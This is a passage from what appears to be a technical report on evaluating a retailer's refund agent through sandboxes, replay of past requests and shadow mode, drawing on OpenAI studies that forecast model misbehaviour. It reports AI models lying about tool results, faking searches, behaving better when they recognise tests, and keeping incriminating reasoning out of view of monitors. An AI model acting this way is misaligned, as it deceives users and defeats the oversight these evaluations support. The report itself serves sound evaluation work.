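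Those were tests of hacking ability, but a refund sandbox can leak in more ordinary ways. If the copied records contain real email addresses and the mail tool still works, customers will receive messages about refunds that don't exist. Before the first run, an engineer should try to reach the live payment service, the mail server and the open internet from inside the sandbox, and every attempt should fail. No password in the sandbox should work in production. The team should also watch outgoing connections during the run. These precautions are needed even if the agent has been told that it has no internet access.

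### What a pass allows

Under the retailer's sheet, the refund agent can move to replay if it meets the sandbox criteria, but it still can't act on real orders. Simulated bulk cancellations don't count towards the 3,000 clean proposals needed to end human approval. A failure is often more informative than a pass. A double payment in the sandbox is a fault to fix before release, unless a fake tool caused it. A clean run covers only the situations the team thought to include, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it.

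Nor does the pass give a failure rate for production. That rate is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where each w is the share of requests of one kind and each p is the agent's failure rate on that kind. A sandbox can help estimate the failure rates, but the team chose the shares when it wrote the scenarios. Suppose the agent fails 20% of the time when the payment service times out and 0.2% of the time otherwise (again, invented figures). If time-outs affect one request in a thousand, the overall rate is 0.22%. If they affect one in twenty, it is 1.19%, which is over the retailer's limit. The payment logs may already contain the share of time-outs, but to learn how often customers confuse two orders or leave out the order number, the retailer has to look at real requests.

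## Replaying recorded work with the new agent

Replaying a random sample of a retailer's past requests tests the agent on each kind of request about as often as customers sent it. If 4% of last month's requests lacked an order number, about 4% of a random sample from that month will too.

Replay is limited because the customers in the record were answering someone else. If the refund agent asks for a photo of the broken kettle and last month's clerk didn't, the record contains no photo. The longer an episode runs, the more likely the new agent is to do something that has no recorded response. The best-documented form of replay therefore stops after a single reply.

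### From recorded conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this form of replay at OpenAI on the models behind ChatGPT. They proceeded as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Cut each conversation just after the chosen message and discard the rest.
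3. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add them to the list.
5. Fix the grading instructions for each kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
6. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding work and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were forms of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

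An AI grader labelled the replies both before and after release, so a good match means the team can predict the grader's labels, which may be wrong.

### How good the forecasts were

Replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, and replay predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of real requests that earlier models had handled badly, was correct in 7. Three of its six misses were on extremist content, where it found no difference between the models.

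For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the hard requests 9 times, little better than chance. Before a release, however, a team knows only which changes its replay predicts will be large. Based on the study's published rates, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. Most of these comparisons were retrospective, and only four of the 13 large changes concern GPT-5.4.

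Replay had more trouble beating the assumption that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of replies graded and K the number flagged. Lower is better. Replay scored better than GPT-5.2's old rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average over all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two times in three by chance.

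The table gives some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

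Replay predicted almost exactly a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast based on the old rates would have missed. But it wrongly predicted a fall in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That behaviour became three times as common, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Because the score gives more weight to common behaviours, the gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out.

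OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. That correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates.

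Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the replay and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts weren't clearly better than those from the hard requests (p = 0.13), but the new ones were (p = 0.006). Correcting a mistake in the comparison raised the second p-value to 0.047. They made this correction after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result should not count as confirmatory. They publish all three versions so readers can see how much the result depended on the changes.

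### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because users ask for different things after the release, or because the replay environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Write r(X→Y) for the rate when model X continues conversations recorded with model Y, and r(X) for X's rate in production. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

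The left side is the forecast's total error. Dividing one replay's rate by the other's isolates the effect of changed requests, because both replays use the same model and environment. Dividing GPT-5.4's replay rate on its own conversations by its production rate isolates the effect of the environment. The two errors can partly cancel each other.

The largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software in production, which they say they have since fixed. A retailer building its first replay will probably make an error of this size too, since OpenAI made one with its own models and records.

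OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the next generation of models, gives a median environment error of a factor of 1.2. This figure covers only disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether the replay now handles calculator hacking or fabricated facts any better. To predict changes, OpenAI compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so that any bias common to both would cancel. From this comparison, it predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the replay too much. A team that wants to check its forecasts should keep the old replay setup until it has done so.

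The requests also affect how often a model misbehaves. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in production than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent records. For example, a retailer that replays June's requests to prepare for January will test the agent on too few requests about unwanted Christmas presents.

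Before its first release, the retailer has no production agent that it can replay on the agent's own work. It can still test the environment by using the clerks' recorded actions to repeat the comparison it ran on its sandbox tools.

### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work. Suppose it recognises a share q of the test cases, fails at rate a in those and at rate b in the others. The test then shows

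observed failure rate = qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose the model never fails when it recognises a test and fails 1% of the time otherwise (invented figures). If it recognises 99% of the cases, the observed failure rate is 0.01%, and if it recognises 5%, the observed rate is 0.95%. If it recognises every case, the observed rate no longer depends on b, the failure rate on unrecognised cases, so running more cases won't help to estimate b.

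Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including coding and mathematics, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Most of these tests seem to have been identifiable from obvious cues in their format, such as exam-style questions. The production conversations it misclassified came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

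These percentages measure what the model can tell when asked, not what it thinks about while working, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning for thoughts about graders or oversight. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of production conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional tests, depending on the test.

A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A low rate of stated suspicion is therefore less reassuring for Astra than for GPT-5.2.

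An agent's ability to recognise a test matters more to the retailer for some failures than for others. An agent that takes shortcuts when it thinks nobody is checking could pass a recognisable test and then cost the retailer money, but one that confuses two similar bulk orders will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test.

### Replaying an agent's tool use

Most of the forecasts above concern ordinary chat, where the recorded conversation contains much of what the model needs. An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If an unreleased model made those calls on live systems, it could cause the harm that the replay was meant to predict.

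Williams and colleagues tried to solve this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it was running on GPT-5.4. They let GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each task, while another model, the tool simulator, supplied the results of its tool calls. The simulator had four aids:

- The original record, so that an identical call could get the identical result, including a passing failure such as a lost connection.
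- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands.
- A database of tool calls and results from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services, to see what a call would probably have returned.

A judge model then compared the real and simulated versions of the same turn to identify the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where random guessing would give 50%.

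But a simulated tool result can look real and still be wrong. Suppose the refund agent tries to refund the same kettle twice. The real payment service would pay again, while the tool simulator replies that the refund already exists. Both replies are ordinary, so a judge has no reason to prefer one, and the replay doesn't show the $80 the retailer would lose in production.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 49.5%. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The researchers also tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, although they strengthened the judge as well. And the original record helps least when the new agent acts differently from the old one, which is when the team most needs to know what would have happened.

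Comparing failure rates is a better test. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour matched those in real use "just about, within error bars". That is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 had produced the original records and was likely to follow them more closely than a new model would. OpenAI also forecast GPT-5.5's rates on coding tasks, but the study does not include a comparison with the rates after release.

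OpenAI has used the method for newer agents too. It reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show how often either one misbehaves.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

In the GPT-5.4 study, OpenAI's researchers tested their own method on their company's models and used one of those models as the grader. No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026, and outsiders would struggle to do one without OpenAI's records. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% accuracy on large changes but omits that replay was no better overall than assuming the old rates still held.

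Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Both also worked on the OpenAI study, where the average error across three models was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. For the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat may therefore help an outside auditor compare chatbots, but the retailer would learn very little from it about refunds.

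The nearest outside evidence comes from Nubank, a bank with a customer-service agent for card deliveries. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tests the agent with simulated customers and tools instead of replaying recorded conversations. It compares 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of the agent, and reports a high correlation between the versions' scores in simulation and in production. With only four versions, however, even unrelated scores would show a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about one time in ten. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

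Nubank used the simulations to decide which versions to test live. Alcobaça and colleagues use the live trial to resolve small or unclear differences, which seems sensible because the simulations predict large changes better than small ones.

### Replaying last month's refunds

The retailer's criterion sheet requires 475 past single-write requests and 475 multi-write ones, with at most one failure in each sample. For each request, the team has to restore the data to its state when the customer wrote. Otherwise the agent will read today's order record, which already shows the refund the clerk paid last month, and conclude that there is nothing left to do. An agent with read-only access to live systems can have the same problem, because those systems show the present state.

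The clerk's decision isn't reliable enough to grade the agent against. If clerks get 1% of refunds wrong (an invented figure), about five of the 475 recorded decisions will be mistakes. If the retailer counted every disagreement with the clerk as a failure, a perfect agent would fail the criterion about 95% of the time. The sheet therefore requires an employee to check each case against the order record. In a larger replay, the retailer could save time by checking only the disagreements, but it would miss cases where the agent and the clerk made the same mistake.

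Some episodes will diverge from the record, for example when the agent asks a question that the clerk didn't ask. Suppose this happens in 40 of the 475 single-write requests and the agent handles the other 435 correctly. The failure rate in the sample could then be anywhere from 0% to 8.4%, depending on how many of the 40 would have failed. Excluding the 40 would probably bias the sample toward easier requests. A simulated customer could answer the agent's new questions, but the retailer should report those episodes separately because they are no longer replays of real work. Multi-write requests will diverge more often, because each write changes what the agent should see next.

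Before the limited-write stage, the retailer should also write down the failure rate it expects. Suppose a larger replay finds 3 wrong refunds in 3,000 requests, and the retailer later finds 12 in its first 3,000 real refunds (these figures are also invented). If the true rates were the same, the real refunds would include this many more errors than the replay only about 2% of the time. The retailer should then find out what the replay missed before using replay to approve the next version of the agent.

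## Running the agent in shadow mode on live work

Replay tests the agent on past customers' requests, using records the team has had to restore. In shadow mode the agent works on live requests alongside the clerk, so the retailer can also see how it handles current problems such as a slow database, a missing field or a product recall. Medical researchers call this arrangement a silent trial.

### Setting up the run

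The retailer handles each request in five steps:

1. Copy the request to the agent before a clerk opens it, so that the order record doesn't already show the clerk's refund.
2. Let the agent read live records through an account that has no permission to write. Block any "read" that also changes something.
3. Intercept the first write the agent attempts, even if it is only a question to the customer.
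4. Save the proposed action immediately, with the agent's version, the records it read, the time it took and its confidence score, which the retailer will need when it sets an approval threshold.
5. Let the clerk handle the request as usual, then compare the two decisions.

The restricted account is a second barrier. If an engineer forgets to intercept one of the tools, the agent still can't pay anyone.

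After the intercepted write, the team can either end the episode, or return an invented result and mark all later steps as simulated. For the 1,700 single-write requests, the first write usually completes the job. For the 300 multi-write requests, shadow mode tests the first decision well, but later decisions depend on results that never happened.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy, also recommends saving predictions when each decision is made instead of reconstructing them from logs. It advises recording who or what made each later correction. If a nightly program edits 50 orders, the retailer shouldn't count those edits as clerks' decisions.

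### Testing the decision and the write

GitHub's guide describes four steps. A workflow first only reports, then previews its proposed writes in "staged" mode, then makes real writes to a safe non-production target, and finally writes to production. GitHub calls the third step "shadow evaluation", but the second step, staged mode, is closer to what this report calls shadow mode.

Staged mode shows what the agent would do, while the test target shows whether the write works. Suppose the agent correctly proposes a $40 refund, but the payment tool expects an amount in cents and would refund only 40 cents. A reviewer who reads only the proposal would approve it, but running it against a test copy of the payment service would show the mistake.

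GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main risk is a poor decision. It recommends the test target when a team needs to check permissions, simultaneous writes or duplicates, or inspect the resulting records. The refund agent needs both. The retailer can run them on the same live requests by saving each proposal and then sending the write to the test copy. Clerks should never use that copy to check whether a customer has been paid.

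### Hiding the proposals

The clerk shouldn't see the agent's proposal before deciding. *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a trial protocol, warns that clinicians who work beside a visible AI system may feel pressure to outdo it or may rely on it too much. Suppose a clerk would have refunded $60 but sees the agent's figure of $40 and copies it. The retailer would record an agreement and lose evidence that the agent may have made a mistake.

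Some teams show the proposals anyway to collect labels inexpensively. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), an auditing agent provides reference answers while human auditors still review every case, which yields labelled cases at no extra annotation cost. But the answers may have influenced the auditors. The retailer can show its clerks the proposals later, to test how well they catch the agent's mistakes.

### How much traffic, and for how long

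Running the agent on all 2,000 weekly requests mainly uses computing time, but judging the results takes people's time. A sensible compromise is to run the agent on every request and judge a sample of the results. Using full traffic also shows how the agent performs at the busiest hour.

Rare requests are another reason to use full traffic. If a segment makes up a share s of requests, the retailer needs about 3/s requests for a 95% chance of seeing that segment at least once. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 500 includes a bulk cancellation. Then 1,500 requests would probably include at least one, but one case is too few to test the agent. The retailer would need seven or eight weeks to collect 30 cases with full traffic, and about 75 weeks with a random tenth of it.

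The period a shadow run covers matters as well as the number of cases. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The researchers ran their model on all 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services from January to June 2024, hid the predictions from clinicians and grouped the results by month. The retailer gets that many requests in about four days, but those days may not include a month-end, a sale or a public holiday.

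The sequential test on the retailer's criterion sheet could pass single-write refunds after 326 clean cases, which arrive in less than two days. So the retailer should also set a minimum period in advance, perhaps four weeks, and spread the sampled cases across it.

### Judging the disagreements

Suppose in one week the agent and the clerks disagree on 8% of the 2,000 requests, or 160 cases (these results are invented). As in replay, the clerk will have made a mistake in some of these cases, and in others the retailer's policy may allow both decisions.

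To sort them, an employee outside the project judges all 160 cases blind. The employee sees the request, the order record and the two decisions in random order. Both decisions are written in the same format because the agent's longer sentences could otherwise reveal which one is its own.

| Result of blind judging | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both decisions acceptable | 130 |
| Clerk wrong, agent right | 16 |
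| Agent wrong, clerk right | 14 |

The first row would include a case where the clerk refunded a faulty kettle and the agent proposed a replacement, if the policy allows either. Such disagreements are common in practice. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) examined 9,370 proposals that support staff rejected over four days. They estimated that 37.2% of the rejections came from the operator's preferences or concerned optional steps.

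The judge can instead be shown one decision at a time. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* did this with ten clinicians, who each reviewed 80 patient encounters. For each encounter, they saw either suggestions from one of two models or the decisions actually made, without knowing the source. A judge who sees only one answer isn't tempted to assume that one of two different answers must be wrong.

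According to the table's figures, the agent was wrong in 14 of 2,000 cases, or 0.7%. But the agent and the clerk can also make the same mistake, so the retailer needs to judge some of the 1,840 cases where they agreed. Suppose it judges 230 of these, chosen at random, and finds one in which both were wrong. That suggests about eight such cases in the week, for a total of 22 agent errors, or 1.1%. With only one error in the sample, however, the 95% upper bound is about 2.1%, or 38 of the 1,840, so the agent could have been wrong in as many as 52 of the 2,000 cases, or 2.6%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the cases where it agreed with the clerk.

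Judging all 390 cases would take 13 hours and cost $780, at the usual 2 minutes and $2 each. This review helps the team understand the disagreements, but for promotion the sheet still requires an employee to check every case in the sequential test, including the agreements.

### Shared errors and inconsistent baselines

Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, used an offline replay to test a replacement for a model that decides which carers to contact about a home-care shift. The new model agreed with the production model's recorded decisions in 91.3% of 880 cases. A professional scheduler then judged all 77 disagreements and 115 of the agreements blind. In the disagreements, the scheduler sided with the new model 48 times and the production model 29 times. A team could judge a shadow run in the same way.

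The published accuracy figures imply that both models were wrong in about 70 of the 803 cases where they agreed, more than twice the 29 cases in which only the new model was wrong. The estimate is rough because it depends on the 115 sampled agreements and one scheduler's opinion.

Scoring the models against the recorded decisions had also hidden a difference between them. By that measure, the new model wrongly approved carers about as often as the production model did when rerun. When scored against the scheduler's decisions, the new model approved 27.3% of the carers it should have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the production model. It also wrongly rejected fewer suitable carers (2.4% against 9.8%), so its overall accuracy was slightly higher. A refund agent with the same pattern would refuse fewer valid claims but pay more invalid ones, and the retailer would need to know both rates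 to decide whether that was acceptable.

When Wang reran 150 of the production model's own prompts, the model repeated its recorded decision only 72.7% of the time. People are inconsistent too, so the retailer could give the same 100 requests to two clerks separately and see how often they agree. If they disagree on 8 of the 100, it would be unreasonable to demand that the agent match a clerk 99% of the time.

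### When agreement hides expensive mistakes

Suppose the agent's 14 mistakes in the table were ten wrong refunds and four wrongly cancelled bulk shipments, the only bulk cancellations that week. If the agent's actions had taken effect, the refunds would have cost $800 and the cancellations $8,000. The agent would have gotten every expensive case wrong even though it agreed with the clerks 92% of the time.

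Eliminating the other 156 disagreements would raise agreement to 99.8%, but the cancellations would still cost $8,000. The retailer should therefore calculate agreement separately for each kind of write and multiply the number of judged errors by the cost of each. If its sequential test covers all 300 multi-write requests that week, the four failures are enough to fail the agent, regardless of their order.

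*Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a shadow run in which a new checker for agents' tool calls ran beside an older rule-based system for more than 11 days. The two systems agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls, which the paper presents as confirmation that the new checker follows existing policy. But if nearly all calls are harmless, a checker that approved everything would also agree with the older system most of the time, so the agreement figure alone is weak evidence.

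The disagreements are more informative. The new checker flagged 157 calls that the old system had passed, and blocked four that were legitimate. The developer reviewed a sample of the 157 and judged the flags correct, but knew the checker's verdict while reviewing, a possible source of bias noted in the paper. *Claw-Eval* (2026), which compares two automatic graders for agents, used a blind review that covered 100 cases on which the graders agreed as well as cases on which they disagreed.

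### Problems that appear on live data

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model they built that failed on live data. It used ultrasound images to predict which infants had a kidney obstruction that would need surgery. In the original test it had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, compared with 50% for guessing.

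In a silent trial of 523 kidneys between August and December 2020, the model scored 0.50 and flagged every kidney as obstructed. The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, because the new patients were younger and the obstructions were more often on the right side. But adjusting the model for age and side raised the score to 0.57 at best. The main cause was that the new images were PNGs, while those in the original data were JPEGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85.

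Kwong and colleagues had found this correction using the first trial's data, so they needed new patients to test it. They retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored about 0.91. A refund agent could fail in a similarly mundane way if the live database writes dates with the day first but the exported records used for replay put the month first.

A shadow run can also reveal false alarms before they disrupt anyone's work. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a checker for an agent's output mistook repeated star ratings for fabricated text on its first live run. The error affected about ten sources and would have recurred daily. The developers fixed it that day, and the checker raised no alarms in the 26-day shadow period that followed. This is good evidence that the fix worked, but it doesn't show that the checker would catch a real fabrication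 on live data.

Disagreements can also show that the agent lacks information. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 8,680 factual claims in support operators' replies against the sources available to their agent and could fully verify only 74.8%. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the agent's data. If a refund clerk knows a kettle has arrived because she phoned the warehouse, the agent may need access to warehouse records rather than better instructions.

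The retailer should also record how long the agent takes, what each episode costs and how many requests it would hand over to a clerk. *The Integrator Advantage* lists unnecessary handovers among the problems that shadow mode reveals. If the agent handed over 15% of requests (an invented figure), clerks would spend 10 hours a week reviewing 300 cases, at a cost of $600. This is only a forecast of their workload. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent deployment can't directly establish that a system saves staff time, because nobody has used its output.

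### How agreement compares with live results

Two studies of customer-support agents report both live results and measures of agreement with staff, although neither used a hidden shadow run. In the first, by Borovkov and colleagues, operators saw the agent's proposals and accepted 92% of the chat transfers but only 51% of the messages. In a later live test with about 15,000 customers per group, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. It reduced operators' active time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, with no statistically significant change in quality. The live system carried out important actions only if a second model had scored them highly, so the acceptance rate for all proposals would have been a poor guide to its performance.

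Stoianov and colleagues compared two versions of their agent, one of which they had trained to follow templates of operators' answers. In offline comparisons that produced a winner, the template-trained version matched the templates better 74% of the time. With live customers, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the other version. A closed conversation doesn't always mean a solved problem, but experts also found critical errors in 2.8% of the conversations they reviewed from the template-trained version, compared with 0.9% for the other. The retailer should choose between versions of its refund agent by their judged errors and what those errors would cost, even if the better version agrees with the clerks less often.

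## What blocked actions hide: side effects, dependencies and reactions

In a shadow run, an employee judges refunds that the agent proposed but nobody paid. A refund can be right for the customer and the order, but the payment could still fail or go through twice. Blocking the agent's writes protects customers, but it also means nobody sees what those writes would have led to.

### The steps after the first blocked write

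In 300 of the retailer's 2,000 weekly episodes (15%), the team never tests the steps after the first blocked write against reality, whether it ends the episode there or continues with a made-up result. The share of writes affected is higher. If each of those 300 episodes needs four writes, the last being a message to the customer, and the other 1,700 need one each, the agent proposes 2,900 writes a week, and 900 of them (31%) come after the first write in their episode.

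Errors in made-up results add up. Suppose the team tells the agent that the cancellation, the refund and the courier booking all worked, and each reply has a 95% chance (an invented figure) of matching what the real system would have returned. If the errors are independent, all three replies are right in about 86% of episodes (0.95³). About 43 of the 300 final messages would then rely on a result that the real system wouldn't have returned, such as a collection that the courier would have refused, and the team couldn't tell from the log which messages those were.

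Made-up results that contradict the order record can also confuse the agent and make it look worse than it is. The size of such errors is hard to predict. OpenAI's worst replay forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because its replay environment differed from production.

The team can partly close this gap by starting a new shadow episode each time a clerk completes a write, with the real result in the record, and asking the agent for the next step. This tests the agent's courier booking after a real cancellation. But the agent always continues from a clerk's decision, so the team doesn't learn whether it would notice and repair its own mistakes.

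Forcing the agent to follow the record has a similar drawback. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, sometimes make the model call the same tool as in the recording so that the recorded result still fits. That works for measuring the load on the computers that run the model, which is their purpose, but testing the agent's decisions requires letting it choose a different tool.

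### What the real tools would have replied

A stub stands in for a tool and returns a fixed answer. The easiest stub to write always returns success, which hides most of what makes payment systems difficult to work with.

| What the payment service may do | Refund example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the amount | The refund is larger than what remains of the original payment | Look for earlier refunds |
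| Refuse permission | The agent's account can read payments but not refund them | Hand the case to a clerk |
| Reject calls that arrive too fast | The agent sends 200 waiting refunds after an outage | Slow down and try again |
| Reject a call because the record is in use | A clerk is refunding another item in the same order | Wait, then check what the clerk did |
| Accept the refund but hold it | The retailer's balance is too low | Tell the customer that the money will take longer |
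| Complete only one of two writes | The cancellation works but the refund fails | Retry the refund, not the cancellation |

The agent has to distinguish a refund request that failed because the record was locked from one whose confirmation was lost. According to *Rate limits*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, a program gets the same error code, 429, when it sends too many requests and when another process has locked the record. Stripe doesn't process a request that fails on a lock, so repeating it is safe. Repeating a refund after a lost confirmation isn't safe, because the first refund may already have gone through. An agent that handles both situations the same way will either pay some customers twice or give up on refunds it could have made.

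Searches can also mislead the agent, because they may not show a change made seconds earlier. Stripe's *Testing use cases* warns programmers not to repeat a request just because the new record is missing from the search results, since that can create a duplicate.

The payment service also doesn't catch every duplicate refund. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that a business can make several refunds against one payment as long as the total doesn't exceed the original amount. That rule would stop a second full refund for a kettle bought on its own, but if a $40 kettle was part of a $200 order, the agent could refund it five times.

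A refund may not be final even when the payment company's reply reports success. If the retailer's balance is too low, Stripe holds card refunds as pending, and refunds to other payment methods fail. A bank can also return the money up to 30 days later, and the retailer must then find another way to pay the customer. At Adyen, another payment company, a bank or card scheme can also reject a refund (*Why did my refund fail?*). In a shadow run, an agent's message that "your refund has arrived" matches the stub's reply, so nobody marks it as wrong.

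A stub that is too permissive can also exaggerate the loss from a mistake. Stripe sends refunds only to the payment method used for the purchase. If the stub accepts any card, an attacker's planted instruction may appear to steal $80 that Stripe would never have sent. The team should still record a failure, because the agent followed the instruction, but it shouldn't count the $80 as a loss.

Suppose the payment service rejects, delays or fails to confirm 2% of refund calls (an invented figure). That is 34 of the 1,700 single-write requests each week, twice the 17 failures that the retailer's 1% limit allows. An agent that would mishandle all 34 could still make no errors in a shadow run, because the blocked calls never reach the payment service.

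The team can fill part of this gap with the real errors that the service returns to clerks. When the service refuses a clerk's refund and the agent has proposed the same one, the team passes that refusal to the agent. The team would get about 136 such cases in four weeks. They wouldn't include errors caused by the agent's own permissions, or by the agent sending refunds faster than any clerk could.

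### Systems connected to the write

A refund also triggers actions in other software. Stripe sends an automatic notice, called an event, whenever somebody creates or changes a refund, and emails the customer if the retailer has turned that setting on. The retailer's programs may respond to the event by returning the item to stock or taking back loyalty points.

Some of these connections appear only when two systems act on the same order. Suppose an old program refunds all orders marked as returned every night. The clerks have learned not to mark an order when they pay the refund themselves, but nobody wrote this down. The agent marks the kettle as returned and pays the customer, and that night the program pays again. In shadow mode, the team blocks the agent's mark, so the program never finds the order. Stripe describes a similar risk with bank debits, where the customer may receive the money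 twice if the retailer issues a refund while the customer's bank is also disputing the payment.

The agent's speed can cause problems even if each refund is correct. Clerks issue refunds throughout the day. The agent might issue Monday's 400 refunds within minutes, before new sales have refilled the retailer's balance, so some would be delayed and others would fail.

The agent's reads in shadow mode are real, and they add to the clerks' own. If the agent reads the payment records 20 times per request (an invented figure), it makes about 171,000 reads in 30 days. Stripe allows an average of 500 reads per transaction over that period, so a retailer with 10,000 payments could make 5 million. The agent would stay far below that limit, though the retailer's own order database may be easier to overload. Reads can also leave traces that mislead staff. If the order system shows who last opened an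 order, a clerk may see the agent's name and assume that a colleague is already handling it.

Before release, the retailer can look for connected systems by following 30 of the clerks' refunds through every system for 24 hours and listing everything that changed. This would reveal the nightly program, but not effects that depend on the agent's account, speed or working hours.

### People who react only to real actions

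Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if the decisions it supports influence the outcome it was meant to predict. A 2023 review with the same main title gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can defeat themselves because drivers who hear of a jam may choose another road. A refund agent may find that claims with a photo are nearly always honest. Once it starts paying claims because they include a photo, dishonest customers will send photos too.

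Suppose 1% of the 2,000 weekly claims are false and the agent would pay half of those (all figures are invented). The shadow run shows 10 wrong refunds a week, a failure rate of 0.5%. After release, customers tell each other which wording works, and the share of false claims rises to 5%. The agent is no worse at recognising false claims and still pays half of them, but it now makes 50 wrong refunds a week, a rate of 2.5%. The weekly loss is $4,000 instead of the predicted $800.

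*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) has a notation that makes the difference clear. D = 0 means that the system is not deployed, and D = 1 that it is. The shadow run estimates

E[loss | do(D = 0)],

while the retailer wants to know

E[loss | do(D = 1)].

E is the average, and "do" means that somebody sets D instead of observing it. A longer shadow run makes the first estimate more precise but no closer to the second.

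Honest customers and staff react too. If the agent asks for a photo, some customers will give up and others will phone. Clerks who expect the agent to handle small refunds may pass it cases they used to check themselves.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model, release it and find that the release has changed the data. The survey also counts adversarial attacks as a form of performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues look for a stable point, where the model's predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. For the retailer, that means remeasuring the share of false claims each time it gives the agent more customers, instead of relying on the 1% from the shadow run.

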